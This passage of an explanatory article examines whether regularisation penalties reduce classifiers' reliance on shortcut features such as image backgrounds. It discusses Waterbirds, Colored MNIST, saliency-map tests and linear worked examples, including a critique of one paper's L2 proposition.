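# Do penalties against shortcut features reduce a model's reliance on them? Evidence from controlled experiments

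## What is a shortcut, and what is a penalty against it meant to do?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to each input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. It learns its rule from examples with known labels, which its developers collect. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs match those labels. The procedure does not restrict which properties of the photograph the model uses, so the model can score well by using one its developers did not intend.

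The usual example is a bird classifier from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with each image labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". Most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land; only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They trained ResNet50, a widely used image network, in the ordinary way. It labelled 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird and background on which it was least accurate.

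The background here is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but whose link to the label changes or vanishes elsewhere. The bird's appearance is the core feature, which determines the label and keeps predicting it when the data change. Definitions vary a little. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, use a definition that also requires a shortcut to be easy to represent. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for a whole decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions.

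Which feature counts as core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that for someone sorting birds by habitat, the background is relevant and the bird is the distraction. The survey also separates shortcuts that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from those that data collection creates (a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures).

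Reliance is how much the model's output changes when the shortcut alone changes. Suppose a classifier gives a gull on a lake a 95% probability of being a waterbird, but gives the same gull only 40% when it is pasted onto a forest background. For that image, the classifier's reliance on the background is 55 percentage points. Two models trained on data with the same shortcut can differ greatly in reliance, because reliance is a property of the trained model.

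### Why ordinary training takes the shortcut

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels. It therefore favours any feature that lowers this average. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which X₁ causes Y, with noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂, with noise of variance 1. The best least-squares prediction of Y from both puts weight 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. With σ² = 10, that is about 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the consequence. More data from the same source will not change these weights, because they are the best ones for predicting data from that source. If something later breaks the link between Y and X₂, the error can grow without limit.

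The model in that example relies on X₂ because it is the better predictor, but a model can also rely on a shortcut that predicts the label less well than the core feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it from the input). In one set of synthetic experiments, the core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times larger in the input. Multilayer networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and the excess grew with depth. Linear models showed little of this bias. On images from Waterbirds, networks identified birds more accurately when the researchers shrank the visible background or removed its colour, which suggests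 that models rely on backgrounds partly because they fill so much of the picture.

A shortcut learned early can also slow the learning of other features. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the correct label. Each example then pushes on the model's output in proportion to 1 − p, so an example at p = 0.99 pushes a fiftieth as hard as one at p = 0.5. If the background alone brings most training images to 0.99 early on, those images contribute almost nothing afterwards to learning about birds. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this mechanism and demonstrates it on points in a plane. Shifting the points just enough for a straight line to separate the two classes by a narrow margin led a network with 500 hidden units to discriminate along one axis and ignore the other. Longer training, several common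 regularisers and a different optimiser all failed to make the network use the neglected axis.

A large network can memorise the exceptions, the 56 waterbirds on land, so they may not correct the model. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinarily trained ResNet50 reached 100% training accuracy even on its worst group, so the training loss showed almost no trace of the problem, but its worst-group accuracy at test time was 60.0%.

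### The general form of a penalty

Most of the methods in this literature change what training minimises:

loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss measures how badly the model's outputs fit the labels. The penalty, or regulariser, is an added term that increases with some property of the model, called the penalised quantity, so that training pushes that quantity down. The developer picks the penalty strength λ before training. At λ = 100, reducing the penalised quantity by 0.01 lowers the total loss as much as reducing the task loss by one. At λ = 0, the model trains on the task loss alone, as in ordinary training. Values of λ do not carry over from one method to another, since each penalty has its own units. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) recommend a λ that makes the two terms similar in size, which in most of their experiments meant 1,000.

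The formula does guarantee something. Write T for the task loss and P for the penalised quantity, and let model A minimise the total at strength a and model B at a larger strength b. Then

T(A) + a·P(A) ≤ T(B) + a·P(B)

T(B) + b·P(B) ≤ T(A) + b·P(A)

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves (b − a)(P(B) − P(A)) ≤ 0, so P(B) cannot exceed P(A). A stronger penalty therefore never raises the penalised quantity, and by the first line it never lowers the task loss either. This assumes that training finds the minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. The argument also doesn't show that a stronger penalty reduces the model's reliance on the shortcut.

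*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) comes close to penalising reliance itself. It estimates how much each attribute of the input really affects the label, then penalises the squared difference between that estimate and the change in the model's output when the attribute changes. A pure shortcut has no true effect on the label, so if the estimate is correct, the penalised quantity is the square of the model's reliance on the shortcut. Training requires pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute. Image-editing code can produce these pairs for brightness or rotation, but they are hard to obtain for many other attributes, and most designers have instead penalised a proxy that is easier to compute.

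### Five things that penalties act on

Penalties against shortcuts use five kinds of stand-in for a model's reliance on them. Some penalties act on the model's weights, and others on the size of its raw outputs. A third group acts on input gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes, or on saliency maps, which show the pixels that matter most to an output. The last two groups involve representations, which are the numbers a network computes partway between input and output, and environments, which are batches of data that each come from one set of conditions, such as one country's cow photographs.

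*Learning Credible Models* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2017) introduces EYE, or "expert yielded estimates", a weight penalty for linear models of patient risk. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes gradient reversal. A second classifier learns to identify each input's data source, or domain, and training flips the sign of its gradient to make the shared representation less useful for that task.

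| Penalty acts on | Named method | Source | Designers' stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | EYE penalty | Wang and colleagues | An accurate linear model whose reasons agree, at least in part, with expert knowledge |
| Size of outputs | Spectral decoupling | *Gradient Starvation* | Decoupled learning of features, so that a strong one does not starve a weak one |
| Input gradients or saliency maps | Input-gradient penalty | Ross and colleagues | Explanations, and through them behaviour, that match domain knowledge |
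| Representations | Gradient reversal | *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* | Features that are invariant across domains and still separate the labels |
| Differences between environments | IRMv1 | Arjovsky and colleagues | A representation on top of which the same classifier is optimal in every environment |

These aims differ, and some are only partly about shortcuts. Gradient reversal was meant to adapt a classifier from one domain to another. Wang and colleagues designed EYE to produce models that doctors would find credible. Later researchers, including Hong and colleagues, examined EYE as a remedy for shortcuts, but a poor result there would not mean that it fails at its original purpose.

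### The chain from penalty to better predictions

When used against a shortcut, all of these methods assume that the penalty lowers the penalised quantity, that lowering this quantity reduces the model's reliance on the shortcut, and that reduced reliance improves predictions where the shortcut fails. Ross and colleagues state explicitly that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. Each step can fail, and an experimenter can test each one separately. The first test is to measure the penalised quantity with and without the penalty. The second is to swap the background behind an unchanged bird to see whether the model's prediction changes, and the third is to score the model on images whose backgrounds point to the wrong label.

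A penalty can fall without reducing the model's reliance on the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues found this problem while designing their own penalty for a model with two stages, a representation and a linear classifier on top. Multiplying the representation by 0.01 and the classifier's weights by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces the candidate penalty by a factor of 10,000. Training could therefore drive the penalised quantity towards zero without changing reliance. They closed this loophole by fixing the classifier in advance. Saliency maps raise a similar concern. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that they can fail sanity checks or change under small perturbations of the input, so a penalty on the map may change the map with little effect on the model's reliance.

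Reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut can also fail to improve the model. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) repeats a warning from earlier work that a model with several shortcuts available may rely more on the others when it loses one. Hong and colleagues found that penalties sometimes suppress core features along with the shortcut, so the model ignores the background but also becomes worse at recognising birds.

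A penalty can also change a model in the wrong direction. Sagawa and colleagues raised the strength of the standard penalty on squared weights from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds. Average test accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. They attribute this to the constrained network no longer being able to fit every training image, so that minimising the average loss sacrificed accuracy on the rare group. Even training accuracy on that group dropped to 35.7%. This penalty was not designed to target shortcuts, so the result does not show whether the methods in the table work. It does show that adding regularisation is not by itself a reason to expect less reliance on shortcuts.

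### Three aims that are easy to confuse

People who say a method "removes" a shortcut may mean that the model does not use it, does not encode it, or performs well without it.

Non-use means that the model does not rely on the shortcut at all, so if the shortcut is an image's background, swapping the background does not change the output. Kumar and colleagues set this goal for attributes with no causal effect on the label. One of their datasets links the sentiment of tweets to a demographic attribute such as race, where non-use may matter regardless of its effect on accuracy.

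Non-encoding means that no probe, a separate classifier trained on the model's internal numbers (its representation), can recover the background from them. If the information is truly gone, the layers above cannot use it. But a model can also encode the background without using it, because the final layer can ignore something that the representation still contains. Requiring non-encoding rules out perfect training accuracy, while requiring only non-use does not. If a representation is statistically independent of the background, so is any label computed from it. In the training data the correct label does depend on the background, so no such representation can get every training label right. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly object that forcing a representation to have the same distribution in every environment imposes the wrong invariance when the core feature's own distribution differs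 between environments.

A model performs well without the shortcut if it is accurate where the shortcut misleads. Zero reliance on the shortcut is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For example, a classifier might compute the score 4 × bird + 1 × background, where each feature is +1 or −1 and a positive score means "waterbird". Flipping the background changes the score by 2, so the classifier uses the shortcut. But the sign of the score always matches the bird feature, so the classifier is right on every image. A model that returns the same answer for every photograph has zero reliance on the background, but it can't tell waterbirds from other birds.

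## How can an experiment show whether a model relies on a shortcut?

In photographs collected from the web, a bird's background varies along with the light, the camera and the season. If a classifier does worse on new photographs, any of these could be responsible. To isolate the effect of a shortcut such as the background, researchers build datasets in which they control the shortcut and know how often it agrees with the label.

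### Building a dataset with a known shortcut

The researcher starts with a task whose core feature is known, such as the shape of a digit. They then add a shortcut to each input (a colour, a hospital tag, an invented word), or select inputs where an existing feature already has the value they want. They also set the agreement rate, the share of training examples where the shortcut matches the label. With two equally common labels, a rate of 50% means the shortcut carries no information about the label. The labels should be equally common because a model can otherwise score well by favouring the more common one, which an experimenter could mistake for reliance on the shortcut.

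The same procedure then produces three test sets. In the aligned set, the shortcut matches the label as often as in training, say 95% of the time. It matches 50% of the time in the balanced set and 5% in the inverted set. If all three sets use the same underlying images, only the shortcut can explain a difference in accuracy between them.

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped the label on a random quarter of the images, so a model that recognised every digit would still be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label on 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in another. It matched on only 10% in the test environment, which makes that environment an inverted test set.

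Networks trained in the ordinary way averaged 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment over ten runs. In the test environment, random guessing would score 50% and predicting from colour alone would score 10%, so the networks relied mostly on colour. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test environment, so the digits were not too hard to learn.

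The flipped labels make this a severe test. When the digit and the colour indicate different labels, the colour is right more often in both training environments, so the classifier with the highest training accuracy always predicts the label indicated by the colour. Any method that overcomes this shortcut must therefore produce a classifier with lower training accuracy.

Waterbirds is easier in this respect, because the species fully determines the label. Sagawa and colleagues counted seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They placed the birds on new backgrounds showing oceans, lakes and two types of forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the test set, each kind appears equally often on both.

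In the Waterbirds results, the average accuracy of 97.3% under ordinary training mostly reflects images whose background matches the bird. The test set is balanced, but the researchers weighted the four groups by their shares of the training set. The labels are also uneven. If the 56 waterbirds on land are 5% of all waterbirds, then waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the 4,795 training images. Low accuracy on waterbirds over land could therefore come partly from the rarity of the label and not only from the background. Waterbirds also tests only one shortcut, and *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) describes as "tenuous" the assumption that data contain only one shortcut.

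Text allows an even cleaner design. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) sampled film reviews and Wikipedia comments, inserted one of two invented words at a random place in each, and set the label by which word they had inserted, regardless of what the text said. They added these texts to the original data, making each dataset 20% larger. In harder versions, the label depended on whether two words appeared together or on their order.

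BERT, a language model from 2018, scored at least 99.7% on marked test texts after training on the mixture. BERT trained only on the original data scored 50%. Only the planted words predict a marked text's label, so the model trained on the mixture must be using them. The design is less suited to testing penalties, because a model that stopped using the planted words would have no core feature to use instead.

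### Removing a shortcut, swapping it, or replacing it with a new one

Removing a background is a different test from replacing it with one the model has never seen. Hidayat (2026) compared several such changes in *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Hidayat placed black digit silhouettes on photographs and gave each digit its own set of photographs, so the photograph alone identified the digit during training.

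One test set reused the training photographs but paired each digit with photographs from another digit's set. A second used photographs that were absent from training. With four photographs per digit, an ensemble that averaged the outputs of eight small networks identified 42.1% of digits in the first test and 67.6% in the second. A model that follows backgrounds it recognises is led to a particular wrong digit in the first test, but it can still do fairly well in the second because it has not learned to link the new photographs to any digit. New photographs can also cause errors unrelated to the shortcut, because they contain textures and shapes that never appeared in training. Hidayat therefore bases the conclusions about the shortcut mainly on the first test.

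Networks trained and tested on images without backgrounds scored about 94%, so the digits alone were enough to do the task. But this does not show how much a network trained with backgrounds relies on them. Blanking the background only at test time would not settle this either, because blank backgrounds would also be new to the network.

### What an accuracy gap can hide

The simplest measure of reliance is the accuracy gap, which is accuracy on aligned data minus accuracy on inverted data. Suppose there are two equally common labels, the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the core feature is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. A model follows the shortcut on a random half of its inputs and the core feature on the other half. Its accuracies are then:

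- aligned: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 80% = 87.5%
- balanced: 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%
- inverted: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 80% = 42.5%

The gap is 45 percentage points. If we flip 20% of the model's answers at random, an accuracy of a becomes 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.2 + 0.6a, so every difference between two accuracies shrinks to 60% of its size. The gap falls to 27 points, even though the model still uses the shortcut on the same half of its inputs.

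A model that really did switch to the core feature on more inputs, and followed the shortcut on only 30% of them, would have the same gap:

| Model | Aligned | Balanced | Inverted | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the shortcut on half its inputs | 87.5% | 65% | 42.5% | 45 points | 40% |
| Same model, 20% of answers flipped | 72.5% | 59% | 45.5% | 27 points | 44% |
| Follows the shortcut on 30% of its inputs | 84.5% | 71% | 57.5% | 27 points | 56% |

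A penalty that only made a model's answers noisier would therefore look like a success if the experimenter reported only the gap. Inverted accuracy would also rise by three points, because randomly flipping answers raises the accuracy of any model that is wrong more than half the time. Balanced accuracy distinguishes the two cases, since it falls from 65% to 59% when the answers become noisier and rises to 71% when the model relies more on the core feature.

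Worst-group accuracy has a similar weakness. In the example, the worst group is the inputs where the shortcut disagrees with the label, and random flips raise accuracy there from 40% to 44%. The measure is still valuable because good results on common cases cannot hide failures on rare ones. But a low score may also come from a rare label or from images that are hard for other reasons. Measuring worst-group accuracy also requires enough examples of each group. In a test set of 1,000 images with the training proportions of Waterbirds, only about 12 would show a waterbird on land, so Sagawa and colleagues balanced their test set.

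### Changing only the shortcut

The most direct way to measure reliance is to change the shortcut alone and compare the model's outputs. In the example above, this alters half of the answers. It still alters half of them after the random flips, as long as the same inputs get flipped both times.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this approach with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to every image in the pre-puberty class. They then added the tag to untagged X-rays that the network had placed in other classes, and measured the share that moved to the pre-puberty class, which they called the spurious score. They classed a model as reliant on the shortcut if its score was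 above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class they tested.

The spurious score counts only changed answers, so it misses a tag that lowers the probability of the model's chosen class from 95% to 55%. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) measures the change in probability instead. The researchers first search a dataset for surface cues that correlate with a label, such as the word "never" in sentence pairs labelled as contradictory. A language model then rewrites each text to remove the cue while keeping the text's meaning. A program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning. The researchers then compare the classifier's probabilities before and after the edit.

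Nine of ten cues passed this test on BERT, but only six did on RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same sentence pairs. A correlation in the data therefore doesn't show that a model relies on it. This kind of evidence also depends on the quality of the edit. A program can swap a background exactly, but a rewritten sentence may differ from the original in more than the cue.

For inputs with many possible shortcut values, Hidayat counted how often the model's answer matched the digit associated with the background. This background-follow rate was near 100% when each digit had only a few photographs, and 26.9% for a single network with eight photographs per digit. Hidayat acknowledges that the rate misses cases in which the background pushes the model towards a digit that is neither the correct one nor the background's.

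### What probes and saliency maps add

Training and testing a probe on aligned data, where the shortcut usually agrees with the label, can give misleading results. If they agree 95% of the time, a probe can predict the shortcut with 95% accuracy from a representation that encodes only the label. On balanced data, where the shortcut is independent of the label, the same probe would do no better than chance. Even then, high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses the shortcut, and low accuracy may only mean that the probe was too simple to extract it.

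Saliency maps seem more informative because they concern the model's output as well as its representation. Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps on models whose reliance on the shortcut they had already measured with the spurious score. They used a similarity index to compare each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the shortcut. They treat scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and scores above 0.75 as high.

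A saliency map that highlights a hospital tag is weak evidence that the model uses the tag. When the researchers knew about the tag and put it in the image, four saliency methods did fairly well on bone-age models that relied on it, with similarity to the ideal map ranging from 0.65 to 0.81. But the maps also highlighted the tag for models that did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. For dog breeds, the simplest method, which maps the input gradient, scored higher on the model that did not rely on the tag (0.76) than on the one that did (0.71).

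The methods did worse when the shortcut was a blurred background, even if the researchers knew to look for it. They also did not reveal an unknown shortcut from images that lacked it. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing the maps that shortcut-reliant and normal models produced for such images. For three of the four methods the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ between the models. But someone inspecting a single model has no second map for comparison, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

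The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Participants gave the model that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 3 when they saw saliency maps and 4 when they saw only its predictions, whether or not they had been warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that rejected the model, with a median rating of 2, had been warned and had also seen results from TCAV, a method that tests how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance.

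For text, the results depended heavily on how the researchers turned gradients into word scores. Bastings and colleagues ranked the words in each marked text by saliency and checked whether the planted words came first. On BERT, ranking words by the length of their gradient vectors recovered 87% to 100% of the planted words, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut. Averaging the components of the same vectors recovered only 34% to 46%. On an LSTM, an older kind of text network, the vector-length method recovered only about half of the planted words in six of nine settings. These figures come from single training runs, but the differences are large. A saliency map can suggest a shortcut to test, but the experimenter still has to change that shortcut in the input and check whether the output changes.

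### Varying how predictive a shortcut is and how easy it is to extract

A penalty might work on a conspicuous shortcut with a weak link to the label and fail on a faint one with a strong link. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to vary how conspicuous the shortcut is separately from how strongly it is linked to the label. Hermann and colleagues do this with artificial inputs built from two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut.

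They first draw a label y, which is either +1 or −1, and then draw each feature from a bell curve with variance 1, centred at y × μ. The sign of the feature serves as a guess at the label. A larger μ makes the guess more reliable, so μ sets the feature's predictivity. The guess is right 90% of the time when μ is about 1.28, and 85% of the time when μ is about 1.04.

Next, they multiply each feature by a factor α, place it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input, and add the two results. A larger α makes the feature more prominent without changing its sign, so it remains equally predictive. They can also make a feature harder to recover by passing it through layers of a random network.

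In one experiment, researchers measured reliance by testing the trained model on a grid of 900 feature combinations, including many in which the features point to different labels. The score is +1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core feature. The researchers then subtracted the score of the statistically optimal classifier, because it also makes some use of the shortcut in their data. The difference measures how much the model relies on the shortcut beyond what is optimal for the training data. A penalty has to aim for less reliance than the optimal classifier shows, because even that amount causes errors on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the label.

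Hermann and colleagues applied the same idea to images of a circle and a square. Each shape's colour represented one of the two features, and its size determined how easy that feature was to extract. When the circle had four times the area of the square, an image network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when it was less predictive than the square's.

One experiment with Waterbirds images held the bird's predictivity at 99% and gradually raised the background's. The network's accuracy rose sharply on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply where they conflicted, while an optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The network's reliance on the background therefore grew more than the increase in the background's predictivity warranted.

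### The controls that a fair test needs

Any trial of a penalty needs a comparison model trained without it, on the same data and with the same settings, because other choices can matter as much as the penalty. With eight photographs per digit, Hidayat's single networks scored 33.1 points higher on shuffled backgrounds when trained with squared error than with cross-entropy. An experimenter who changed the loss and added a penalty at the same time could not tell which one had helped.

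If a penalty requires shortcut labels, the experimenter should also test rebalancing alone, which uses the same labels to resample the training data until the shortcut no longer predicts the answer. A penalty that does no better than rebalancing adds little, even if it clearly beats ordinary training.

An irrelevant-target control applies the same penalty at the same strength to a random or irrelevant feature. If this helps just as much, the benefit does not come from suppressing the shortcut. Researchers have found such a case in visual question answering, where models answer questions about pictures. By contrast, Ravuru and Srivastava found cues in sentiment data that correlated with the label but that the classifier did not use, and debiasing against those cues did not help. This is weaker evidence than a true irrelevant-target control, which would compare relevant and irrelevant targets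 for the same model on the same data.

Experiments also need several random seeds, both for the network's starting weights and for how the shortcut is planted. Hidayat used five generated datasets and four training runs on each. The largest gain on shuffled backgrounds from using eight networks instead of one was 17.1 points, but the 95% confidence interval still ran from 8.4 to 26.8. A single run could easily have shown a much smaller or larger effect.

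Researchers also need to test a range of penalty strengths λ and measure the penalised quantity, the reliance and the balanced accuracy at each value. If λ is so high that the model gives every input the same answer, the gap and the reliance will both look perfect, but balanced accuracy will drop to 50%. Researchers also need to report what data they used to choose λ, since a developer may have no unbiased data for this.

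Finally, the experiment should vary the strength of the shortcut. Hidayat kept the agreement rate at 100% but varied the number of photographs per digit, which changed how hard the shortcut was to learn. With four photographs, increasing the ensemble from one network to eight raised accuracy on shuffled backgrounds only from 37.5% to 42.1%. With eight photographs, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 88.4%, and with 32 or more, a single network exceeded 91%. An experimenter who tested only one of these settings could have concluded that ensembles were nearly useless, very effective or unnecessary. For a penalty, the experiment should vary the agreement rate starting from 50%, where there is no shortcut to suppress and any loss of accuracy is due to the penalty alone.

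## Do penalties on a model's weights remove the shortcut?

A linear model's output is a weighted sum of its features, so raising one feature by a unit changes the output by that feature's weight. The weight on a shortcut is therefore the model's reliance on it, and shrinking that weight directly reduces reliance. But most weight penalties also shrink the weights on core features, and the model still has to fit the labels. Whether the shortcut loses weight depends on which combination of features fits the labels with the smallest penalty.

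### Four ways to charge for weight

Hong and colleagues compared four weight penalties on a linear model that predicts a label from three kinds of features. Known concepts, such as a bird's beak, are causes of the label that an expert has named. Unknown concepts also cause the label, but nobody has named them. The rest are shortcuts. A pre-trained network extracts the unknown concepts and the shortcuts together, so the developer cannot tell them apart.

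Write c for the weights on known concepts and w for the weights on everything else, including shortcuts. The penalties are:

- **L1**, or lasso: the sum of the absolute values of w, written ‖w‖₁. It tends to set some weights to exactly zero.
- **L2**, or ridge: the sum of the squares of w. It prefers many small weights to one large one. Weight decay in neural networks is usually an L2 penalty on all the weights.
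- **EYE**: ‖w‖₁ + √(‖w‖₁² + ‖c‖₂²), where ‖c‖₂² is the sum of the squares of c. A lone weight of 1 costs 1 on a known concept and 2 on any other feature, so the penalty favours known concepts.
- **Causal-effect penalty**: the square of each weight, divided by the estimated size of that feature's effect on the label. A weight on a feature with an estimated effect of 0.001 costs 1,000 times as much as the same weight on a feature with an effect of 1.

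The last formula is a version of the linear case of Kumar and colleagues' method. In general, their method compares changes in the model's output with estimated effects. Of the four penalties, only the last can treat an unknown concept differently from a shortcut.

### Three planted shortcuts

For their synthetic tests, Hong and colleagues drew two known concepts and two unknown concepts from independent bell curves with variance 1. They set the label to

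Y = 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂

and built the shortcut S in three different ways. In the test data, S was random and unrelated to everything else. To measure reliance, they fed the trained model 100 random values of S and took the standard deviation of its outputs, which is zero if the model ignores S. The penalty strength was 0.001.

| Shortcut in the training data | L1, L2 and EYE | Causal-effect penalty |
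|---|---|---|
| From known concepts: S = 1.5C₁ − 0.5C₂ | Remove the reliance | Removes it |
| Mostly from unknown concepts: S = −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ | Increase the reliance | Removes it |
| From the label: S = Y + noise | Fail to reduce the reliance | Removes it |

The causal-effect penalty had a large advantage because the researchers specified which feature was the shortcut. They set the shortcut's effect to 0.001 and every other effect to 1 by hand, to study the penalty separately from errors in estimating effects. Its success therefore shows what the penalty can do once somebody has identified the shortcut. In a linear model, a developer who knew that S was the shortcut could delete it instead.

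The sizes of the penalties explain most of the other results. When S comes only from known concepts, L1 and L2 penalise the weight on S but not those on C₁ and C₂, so the model can avoid the penalty without losing accuracy. When S comes mostly from unknown concepts, the equations imply that Y = 4C₁ + S. The model can then replace both unknown concepts, which have a combined L1 penalty of 1 + 2 = 3, with a single weight of 1 on S. The researchers standardised the inputs, which raises the penalty for S to about 2.3, but it is still the smaller penalty. The total EYE penalty is also lower for the solution that uses S, at 6.9, than for the true causes, at 8.0.

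The failure on the label-based shortcut is harder to interpret. The printed equation for Y contains no noise, so the true causes predict it perfectly, while any weight on S adds noise to the prediction. A linear model trained to completion without a penalty would give S no weight, and a penalty of 0.001 would barely change that. The model's reliance on S in this test therefore probably came from stopping training too early, so the result is weak evidence about the penalties.

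### L1 prefers a shortcut that bundles several causes

In a smaller example, the L1 penalty alone makes a model drop the causes and keep only the shortcut. Let U₁ and U₂ be independent causes with variance 1, let Y = U₁ + U₂, and let the shortcut be S = (U₁ + U₂)/√2, which also has variance 1. A model can predict Y perfectly with a weight of 1 on each cause, for an L1 penalty of 2, or with a weight of √2 on S alone, for a smaller penalty of about 1.41.

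The more causes the shortcut summarises, the more a model can reduce its penalty by using the shortcut instead. With nine equally important causes, the penalty is 9 if the model uses them all and 3 if it uses a standardised shortcut that combines them. A preference for few features usually makes a model easier to interpret, but here it favours the shortcut, which will stop working.

The L2 penalty is lowest when the model relies equally on both routes. Using the causes alone gives a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, and using S alone also gives 2, but weights of 0.5 on each cause and 0.71 on S give only 1. Hong and colleagues saw the same contrast between L1 and L2 in their experiment with unknown concepts, where L1 put all the weight on S and L2 spread it over S and the unknown concepts.

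### L2 can create reliance where there was none

Hong and colleagues nevertheless present a proposition that L2 and the causal-effect penalty never enlarge the shortcut's weight. A model with two features, U and the shortcut S, can test this. Let U and S have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let Y = U. Without a penalty, least squares gives U a weight of 1 and S a weight of 0.

With an L2 penalty of strength λ on both weights, the best weights solve two equations:

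(1 + λ)·u + 0.9·s = 1

0.9·u + (1 + λ)·s = 0.9

At λ = 0.1 the solution is u = 0.725 and s = 0.225. The penalty has created reliance on the shortcut. The same equations give the weights at other strengths:

| λ | Weight on U | Weight on S | Penalised quantity (u² + s²) | Squared error with S shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.908 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.576 | 0.126 |
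| 0.44 | 0.499 | 0.313 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.219 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.013 | 0.843 |

The penalised quantity falls at every step, which follows from the general argument about penalties. Reliance on the shortcut S rises until λ is about 0.44, then falls. Even as it falls, the weight on the core feature U shrinks faster, so the shortcut's relative influence keeps growing. At λ = 10 the two weights are almost equal, and the model predicts very little.

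This happens because L2 shrinks a model's weights most in the directions where the training data vary least. If the data have variance v along some direction, L2 multiplies the model's weight in that direction by v/(v + λ). In this example U and S usually rise and fall together, so the data have a variance of 1.9 along their shared direction and only 0.1 along the direction in which they differ. At λ = 0.1, the penalty multiplies the sum of the two weights by 0.95 and their difference by 0.5. Both the sum and the difference started at 1, so they are now 0.95 and 0.5, and the weight on S has risen from 0 to (0.95 − 0.5)/2 = 0.225. L2 therefore mainly weakens the model's distinction between the core feature and the shortcut, which the training data rarely require.

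The appendix proof of the proposition goes wrong at this point. It uses a rotation matrix Q to express the weights as components along the directions in which the data vary, and correctly shows that plain L2 shrinks each component. It then drops Q and treats these components as the weights on individual features. For L2, this is valid if the unknown concepts and shortcuts are uncorrelated after accounting for the known concepts, but then the shortcut could not stand in for an unknown concept.

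The paper's own experiments also contradict the proposition. Its plots of the treatment effect show that L2 increased reliance on the shortcut built from unknown concepts. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues varied the correlation between a shortcut and one unknown concept, and measured the squared error on test data where the shortcut was random. At a correlation of −0.04, L2 reduced the error from 0.76 to 0.0001. At 0.41, L2 raised the error from 0.24 to 1.48, and EYE raised it to 5.89. L1 kept the error at zero up to a correlation of 0.33, but at 0.41 it did no better than no penalty. The causal-effect penalty, again supplied with the right answer, kept the error at or below 0.0002. Training error was almost zero in every case, so it did not indicate which models would do badly on the test data.

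### Aiming the penalty at the shortcut

In the two-feature example, a targeted penalty solves most of the problem. With a penalty strength of 100 on S and 0.1 on U, the weights become 0.908 on U and about 0.001 on S. The result still contradicts the proposition, since S had no weight before, but the increase is negligible.

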